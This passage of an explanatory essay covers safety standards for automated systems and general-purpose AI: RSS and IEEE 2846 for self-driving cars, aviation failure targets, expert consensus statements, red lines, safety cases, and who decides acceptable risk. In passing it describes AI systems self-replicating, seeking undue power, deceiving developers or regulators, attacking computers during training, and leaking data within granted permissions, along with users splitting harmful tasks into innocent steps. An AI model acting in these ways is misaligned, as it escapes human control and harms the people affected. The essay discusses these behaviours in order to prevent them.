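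Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerating at up to 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car travels 15.4 metres before braking, reaches 31.5 metres per second, and needs another 124 metres to stop. The front car stops in 56.3 metres, so the rear car must stay about 83 metres behind.

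The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 83 m |
| The front car may brake at up to 10 m/s² | 94 m |
| The rear car always brakes by at least 8 m/s² | 21 m |
| The front car hits a wall and stops at once | 139 m |

Many drivers learn to keep a gap of two seconds, which is 60 metres at this speed. Under the same rule, a self-driving car could have a valid proof whether it kept 83 metres or 21 metres. Other drivers would often move into the 83-metre gap, while a gap of 21 metres would alarm the car's passengers.

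*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that cars following the rule do not collide with the car ahead. It then turns the model into Python code by steps that preserve the proof, and uses monitors to measure whether simulated cars behave as the model assumes.

RSS also assigns responsibility for accidents. A driver who follows too closely, for example, is at fault for hitting the car in front. If every car obeyed all the rules, there would be no accidents. But *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that RSS permits assertive driving and forbids aggressive driving, and that the line between them depends on what a particular society accepts.

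### What the driving standard leaves open

In April 2022, the IEEE, an engineers' association, published IEEE 2846, a standard for the assumptions behind such rules. The standard lists common driving situations, such as following another vehicle or approaching a pedestrian crossing, and the assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in each. When a vehicle is following a car, for example, developers must assume some limit on how hard the car in front can brake.

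The standard does not set that limit. Slides from January 2022 (IEEE, 2022) present each assumption as an inequality without a number, such as "deceleration is at most β_max". The limits have to cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which means technically possible behaviour with "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The developer decides what rate counts as credible. The slides mention only two existing regulations that give such numbers. One is a German rule that lets developers assume the car in front brakes at no more than 10 m/s², the value in the second row of the table.

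It would be hard for experts to agree on what walking or running speed to assume for pedestrians. The working group reviewed 30 technical documents and found average walking speeds at crossings of about 1.5 to 2 metres per second, and a maximum of 12.4 for someone running across a junction, which is faster than the average speed of the 100-metre world record. To allow for the lowest of these speeds, the delivery robot from earlier sections would have to start braking when anyone came within 2.9 metres. To allow for the highest, it would have to start braking at 16 metres, and no robot could work on a busy pavement if it had to do that.

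IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024) adds guidance on how to choose values for a given situation and how to validate them. Two companies could follow it carefully and still choose different values.

IEEE also excludes errors in perception and prediction, and warns that the standard doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system. In the first example, if a perception error made the car measure the front car's speed as 30 metres per second when it was really 27, the car would keep a gap nearly 11 metres too short.

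The engineer Philip Koopman and two co-authors raised further problems with RSS in 2019. The formula needs reliable braking values, which vary with the tyres, the slope and the road surface. If the rear car is on ice and can brake by only 1 m/s², while the front car has reached dry road, the safe distance grows to 455 metres. The formula can also miss collisions that happen partway through braking, because it compares only where the two vehicles stop.

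For example, suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s can brake at 8 m/s². It is following a lorry travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 4 m/s² at most. If we ignore the response time, the formula gives a safe distance of 6.25 metres, because both vehicles would then stop at the same point. But the car is closing the gap at 10 m/s when braking starts, and it hits the lorry after about 0.7 seconds. The correct distance is 12.5 metres.

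These criticisms don't defeat the approach. Koopman and his co-authors could find the missing case because Mobileye had published a formula, and they proposed an extended version. But the criticisms show that experts would have to agree on more than a formula. In the slides, the working group claimed that "only IEEE 2846 provides a framework for acceptable risk". This overstates what the standard provides, because it sets no level of tolerated risk and no criteria for passing or failing.

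### Aviation's one in a billion

Aviation regulators did agree on numbers. For large passenger aircraft, European and American guidance sets limits on how often equipment failures may occur, depending on how bad the consequences would be:

| Effect of the failure | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major (for example, much more work for the crew) | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous (for example, serious injury to a few people on board) | 1 in 10 million |
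| Catastrophic (usually the loss of the aircraft) | 1 in a billion |

Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from accident records. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowed rate equally among them, which gives one per billion hours for each. The figure of 100 was a convenient guess, but it gave engineers a target for each part of the aircraft.

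The target does not apply to software in the same way. Butler and Finelli showed that nobody can measure failure rates that low by testing, so regulators instead accept evidence that the developer followed a process whose strictness depends on how much damage a fault could do. Since 2011, an aviation industry supplement on formal methods has also allowed a proof to replace some of the tests. So even in the field with the clearest numbers, experts agreed on a tolerated risk for the aircraft and a method for its software without a calculation that connects the two.

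Several conditions made agreement easier in both fields. The task is narrow, since a car can only steer, accelerate and brake. People agree on a measure of harm, such as whether a plane has crashed. Decades of records show how often accidents happen and why. It is also clear enough who is responsible for what. The rear driver has to keep a safe distance, and the manufacturer has to show that the aircraft meets the rules.

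A general-purpose AI system meets none of these conditions well. The same model writes poems, gives medical advice and operates other software. People disagree about whether some of its effects are harmful. Companies keep records of incidents, but the catastrophes that most worry many researchers have never happened, so there are no records of them. When a user follows bad advice, the user, the company that built the application and the company that trained the model can each blame the others.

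### What experts have agreed about general-purpose AI

In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to set priorities for AI safety research. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several Chinese institutes, as well as Dalrymple and Tegmark. The resulting *Singapore Consensus* (2025) describes formal verification as giving a complete guarantee under stated assumptions. It supports research on verified programs, on world models with formal guarantees, and on building systems from smaller verified parts. But it concludes that no current method can give strong assurances about how frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models, will behave.

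They are no more optimistic about specifications. They call disagreement among people about how AI should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem", and recommend procedures that people accept as fair, such as voting. Even one person's preferences can change or contradict each other. Harmful requests are also hard to separate from harmless ones, because a user can split a dangerous task into steps that each look innocent. A specification that judged every reply separately would approve all the steps.

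After a second meeting in Singapore in May 2026, contributors from 13 countries updated the priorities. They still considered quantitative guarantees neither common nor practical for frontier systems, and gave more attention than before to helping society withstand failures and misuse.

These conclusions have impressively broad support, since competing companies and countries took part. However, agreeing that a problem deserves research is much easier than accepting a limit on what one may build. The participants suggested that developers might benefit from sharing carefully defined risk thresholds, even with competitors, but proposed no numbers.

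In the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee of engineers and computer scientists similarly concluded that existing formal verification methods cannot feasibly scale to give meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models, the large models that companies adapt to many tasks. The committee also said that the networks in verification competitions were orders of magnitude smaller than the best perception models. Verifiers have since handled a much larger network, but some of the properties they checked were very narrow.

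The committee's most useful idea is that a standard should state which data developers must collect and how good it must be, because training data takes the place of the written specification that a conventional component would have. The committee also wants public test sets that divide a task into scenarios and state how severe a failure would be in each. Developers would then have to keep the risk below a limit for every plausible mix of scenarios.

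For example, suppose a self-driving car has a 1 in a million chance of an accident per kilometre in clear weather and a 1 in 10,000 chance in fog. In a region where 1% of driving is in fog, its average risk is about 2 in a million. If fog makes up 20% of driving, the risk is about 21 in a million. A car tested only in the first region could meet a limit of 10 in a million but exceed it in the second. A rule requiring the car to meet the limit for every mix from 0% to 20% fog would reveal the problem before anyone sold the car.

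The National Academies study excludes security and the role of the people who operate these systems. Both matter a great deal for AI agents, because attackers may try to misuse these agents and users decide what they are allowed to do.

### Which properties could a standard require?

A property is a good candidate for a standard if it is precise enough to check and people with different interests would support it. Some proposals do well on only one of these criteria.

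| Property | What a computer could check | What people would still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Whether data crosses a fixed boundary | Which systems need isolating |
| Acting only within granted authority | Whether each action is on a list of permissions | How much to permit for each task |
| No unauthorised self-replication | Where the weights are stored and run | What counts as a copy or a successor |
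| No substantial help with weapons of mass destruction | Only substitutes, such as whether a filter flags a reply | What help is "substantial" |
| No undue increase in power | Little, apart from specific actions such as renting computers | What power is, and how much is "undue" |

Network isolation is the most precise of these specifications, because a specification can define nearly every term in the network rule described earlier. Security engineers already isolate dangerous or secret systems. Few companies would accept isolation for ordinary products, though, because customers want assistants that can search the web and send messages. Experts could more easily agree to require it in particular situations, such as when a developer tests a new model for dangerous abilities.

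A rule about granted authority would suit more systems. It could take the form

□ (the agent does x → x is in G)

where G is the set of actions that someone has permitted. If an agent starts helpers, the standard could require each helper's permissions to be a subset of its parent's. By induction, no helper can then do anything that the original agent could not, however long the chain. This is an old principle in computer security called least privilege, and the participants in the 2026 Singapore meeting made it the first of ten principles for managing AI agents. They drew on the practices of leading developers, so it probably has wide support.

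An agent can follow the rule and still do harm with the permissions it has. One that may read a payroll file and send emails can email the file to a stranger. Splitting the permissions between two agents doesn't help if the agent that reads the file can pass its contents to the one that sends emails. Permissions therefore have to cover combinations of actions and the movement of data. Someone has to write them for every task, and users who find this tedious may grant every permission instead.

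Scientists concerned about catastrophe have given more attention to self-replication. In March 2024, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, signed a statement in Beijing proposing five red lines. Signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. One red line is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The others concern seeking undue power, helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks autonomously, and deceiving developers or regulators about whether a system could cross the other lines.

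A computer can easily recognise an exact copy by comparing fingerprints of the two sets of weights. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and the statement also covers new systems of similar or greater ability. A smaller model trained on the original's answers might count as a successor, and nobody has a formal measure of ability that would settle whether it does. The statement also forbids systems that are *able* to replicate themselves, even if they never do. Any agent that can run ordinary commands on a computer with access to its own weights can copy them, so whether it can replicate itself depends more on its surroundings than on the model.

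A standard could isolate an AI system's weights by requiring that they never leave certain machines and that only approved machines run them. This would not stop the system from training a successor on approved machines, but a second rule requiring separate permission for large training jobs could cover that. Experts could agree on both rules even if they disagree about what a "successor" is.

The other red lines use words such as "unduly" and "substantially", which let people with different views sign the same statement. This is useful in politics, but a verifier would need a threshold. Developers can measure whether a model's help makes volunteers better at some steps of a dangerous task, although deciding how much improvement is too much is harder.

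The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, leaves the definitions even more open, offering examples of red lines instead of a fixed list. It asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, and more than 70 organisations supported it at its launch. These supporters want limits but might not choose the same ones. At the 2026 Singapore meeting, researchers' priorities for further work still included clear red lines that developers could apply in practice.

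Experts may find it easier to agree on the form of the evidence than on any of these properties. A standard could require developers who claim a proof to publish the exact statement proved, a file that an independent checker accepts, and a list of every assumption the proof relies on. People who disagree about what a system should do could still use such a standard, because they would know what had been proved. Many companies would object to publishing details of their systems, so the standard might have to let an outside inspector examine those details in private.

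### Safety cases when no full proof exists

For most AI systems, developers can prove some properties and must rely on tests or expert opinion for the rest. A safety case combines the proofs, test results and expert opinion into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The UK nuclear industry introduced safety cases in 1965, and operators of railways, offshore oil platforms and military aircraft later adopted them.

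Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. For the company agent from earlier sections, part of one might look like this:

- Claim: the agent leaks no company data.
- Argument: data can leave only over the network, through physical signals or with a person, and the company has controlled each route.
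- Evidence: a proof about the network switch, measurements of radio signals outside the building, and spot checks on staff.

The proof supports only one branch of the argument. If it limited the risk from the network to one in a billion a year, but spot checks suggested a 1% chance that an employee would pass on something secret, the company could not claim a total risk below about 1%. Writing the argument down shows managers that a better proof would be a waste of money. It also lets a reviewer point out any route the company forgot, such as discarded hard drives.

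Lee and colleagues explain why safety cases are harder to write for AI than for aircraft. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification, but developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. They often have no independent standard of correct behaviour, so they argue that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces, whose own performance may never have been assessed. The company responsible for an application may also depend on a model that another company can update without notice, which could leave the safety case describing an outdated version.

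Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise the safety cases that researchers have proposed for frontier AI. The argument in these is mostly that a finished model is safe to release because tests found no dangerous ability or behaviour. In established industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aircraft, which are safe because engineers reduced the risks throughout development, not merely because test flights ended without a crash. They also found that one published template supported a claim with evidence but gave no argument to connect the two.

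They also fear "paper safety", in which a company writes the safety case to justify a decision it has already made. This is a serious danger with AI developers, who would usually write the case themselves and lose money if it failed. An outside reviewer can help only with access to the evidence and the power to delay a release.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed using safety cases for training runs. This would answer part of the criticism, because a model can be dangerous before release, for example if it attacks other computers during training. A case written before training would rely on predictions about abilities the model doesn't have yet. It could more realistically show that the training computers would contain the model even if those predictions were wrong, and formal proof is strongest for claims of that kind.

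Feakins and colleagues doubt that formal methods can cope with general-purpose neural networks, partly because engineers have long questioned whether these methods are practical even for modest software. The recent proofs about 123 open-source libraries have weakened the concern about software, but the doubt about neural networks still stands. Proofs will therefore probably support individual branches of a safety case long before they can replace the whole case.

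### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Every safety case leaves some risk. UK law often requires industrial companies to reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". A company may stop adding safeguards only when the cost of another would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

Suppose a safeguard costs £1 million a year and reduces the annual chance of one death from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. It saves an average of 0.009 lives a year, which works out at more than £100 million per life. A regulator would probably not insist on it. If the same safeguard instead reduced the annual chance of an accident that kills a million people from 2 in a million to 1 in a million, it would save an average of one life a year for £1 million, and most regulators would insist on it.

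This calculation becomes unstable for the worst risks. Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of an existential catastrophe appears infinite, so even a negligible chance of one would outweigh any cost. Counting eight billion deaths instead would make the severity finite, but people who also count future generations would use a far larger number, and no measurement can settle who is right. The probabilities are equally uncertain, because there are no accident records from which to estimate them.

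Experts are the best people to estimate how likely an accident is and whether a proof is valid, but that doesn't entitle them to decide how much danger other people should accept. Many of them also work for the companies that would benefit, or have strong views about AI. In the practice Feakins and colleagues describe, the "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The risk owner for a frontier model would usually be the developer, although most of the people at risk are neither its customers nor its employees.

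Regulators have a better claim to set safety targets, because they act under laws that voters can change. They already do this in aviation, where passengers can also choose not to fly. But people cannot avoid the risk from an AI system that might help someone start a pandemic, and a regulator in one country has no mandate from people in another. Regulators also depend on experts for the estimates, so a company that knows much more than its regulator can influence the decision.

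Asking the public directly also has difficulties. In one survey, only half the respondents accepted the crash rate for self-driving cars that He and colleagues cite. Few people clearly understand how one in a million differs from one in 10 million, and answers may change with the wording of the question. Longer discussions, in which a representative group hears from experts and questions them, can produce more considered answers, but they take time and involve few people.

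Before ARIA changed the direction of its Safeguarded AI programme, it invited researchers to work on tools to help groups deliberate about specifications and acceptable risks. It also wanted methods, such as voting rules and bargaining formulas, for combining preferences that discussion cannot reconcile.

To see why the method matters, suppose a town is choosing a rule for delivery robots. The numbers show how much each group would gain or lose compared with having no robots:

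| Rule | Parcel customers | Wheelchair users |
|---|---|---|
| Robots may go at walking speed everywhere | +12 | −2 |
| Robots must leave the pavement clear for wheelchairs | +7 | +2 |
| Robots must always go slowly | +3 | +4 |

If everyone votes, the customers win because there are more of them, and the town chooses the first rule. Adding up the gains also favours the first rule, which totals 10, against 9 for the second and 7 for the third. The mathematician John Nash's 1950 bargaining formula excludes any option that leaves a group worse off than no agreement would, then picks the one with the largest product of gains. The products are 14 for the second rule and 12 for the third, so the town chooses the second.

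Nash's formula is more practical than adding because nobody has to decide how much a customer's convenience is worth compared with a wheelchair user's safety. If the customers' numbers were all ten times larger, the products would all be ten times larger too, and the choice would stay the same. The formula also protects small groups.

But the outcome depends on what happens without an agreement. If the company may already run its robots at walking speed everywhere, customers would lose from either of the other rules, so they have no reason to bargain. AI developers are in a similar position wherever the law lets them release a system unless someone proves it dangerous. Before experts or the public can negotiate an acceptable risk, lawmakers have to decide whether a developer needs permission to release a system.
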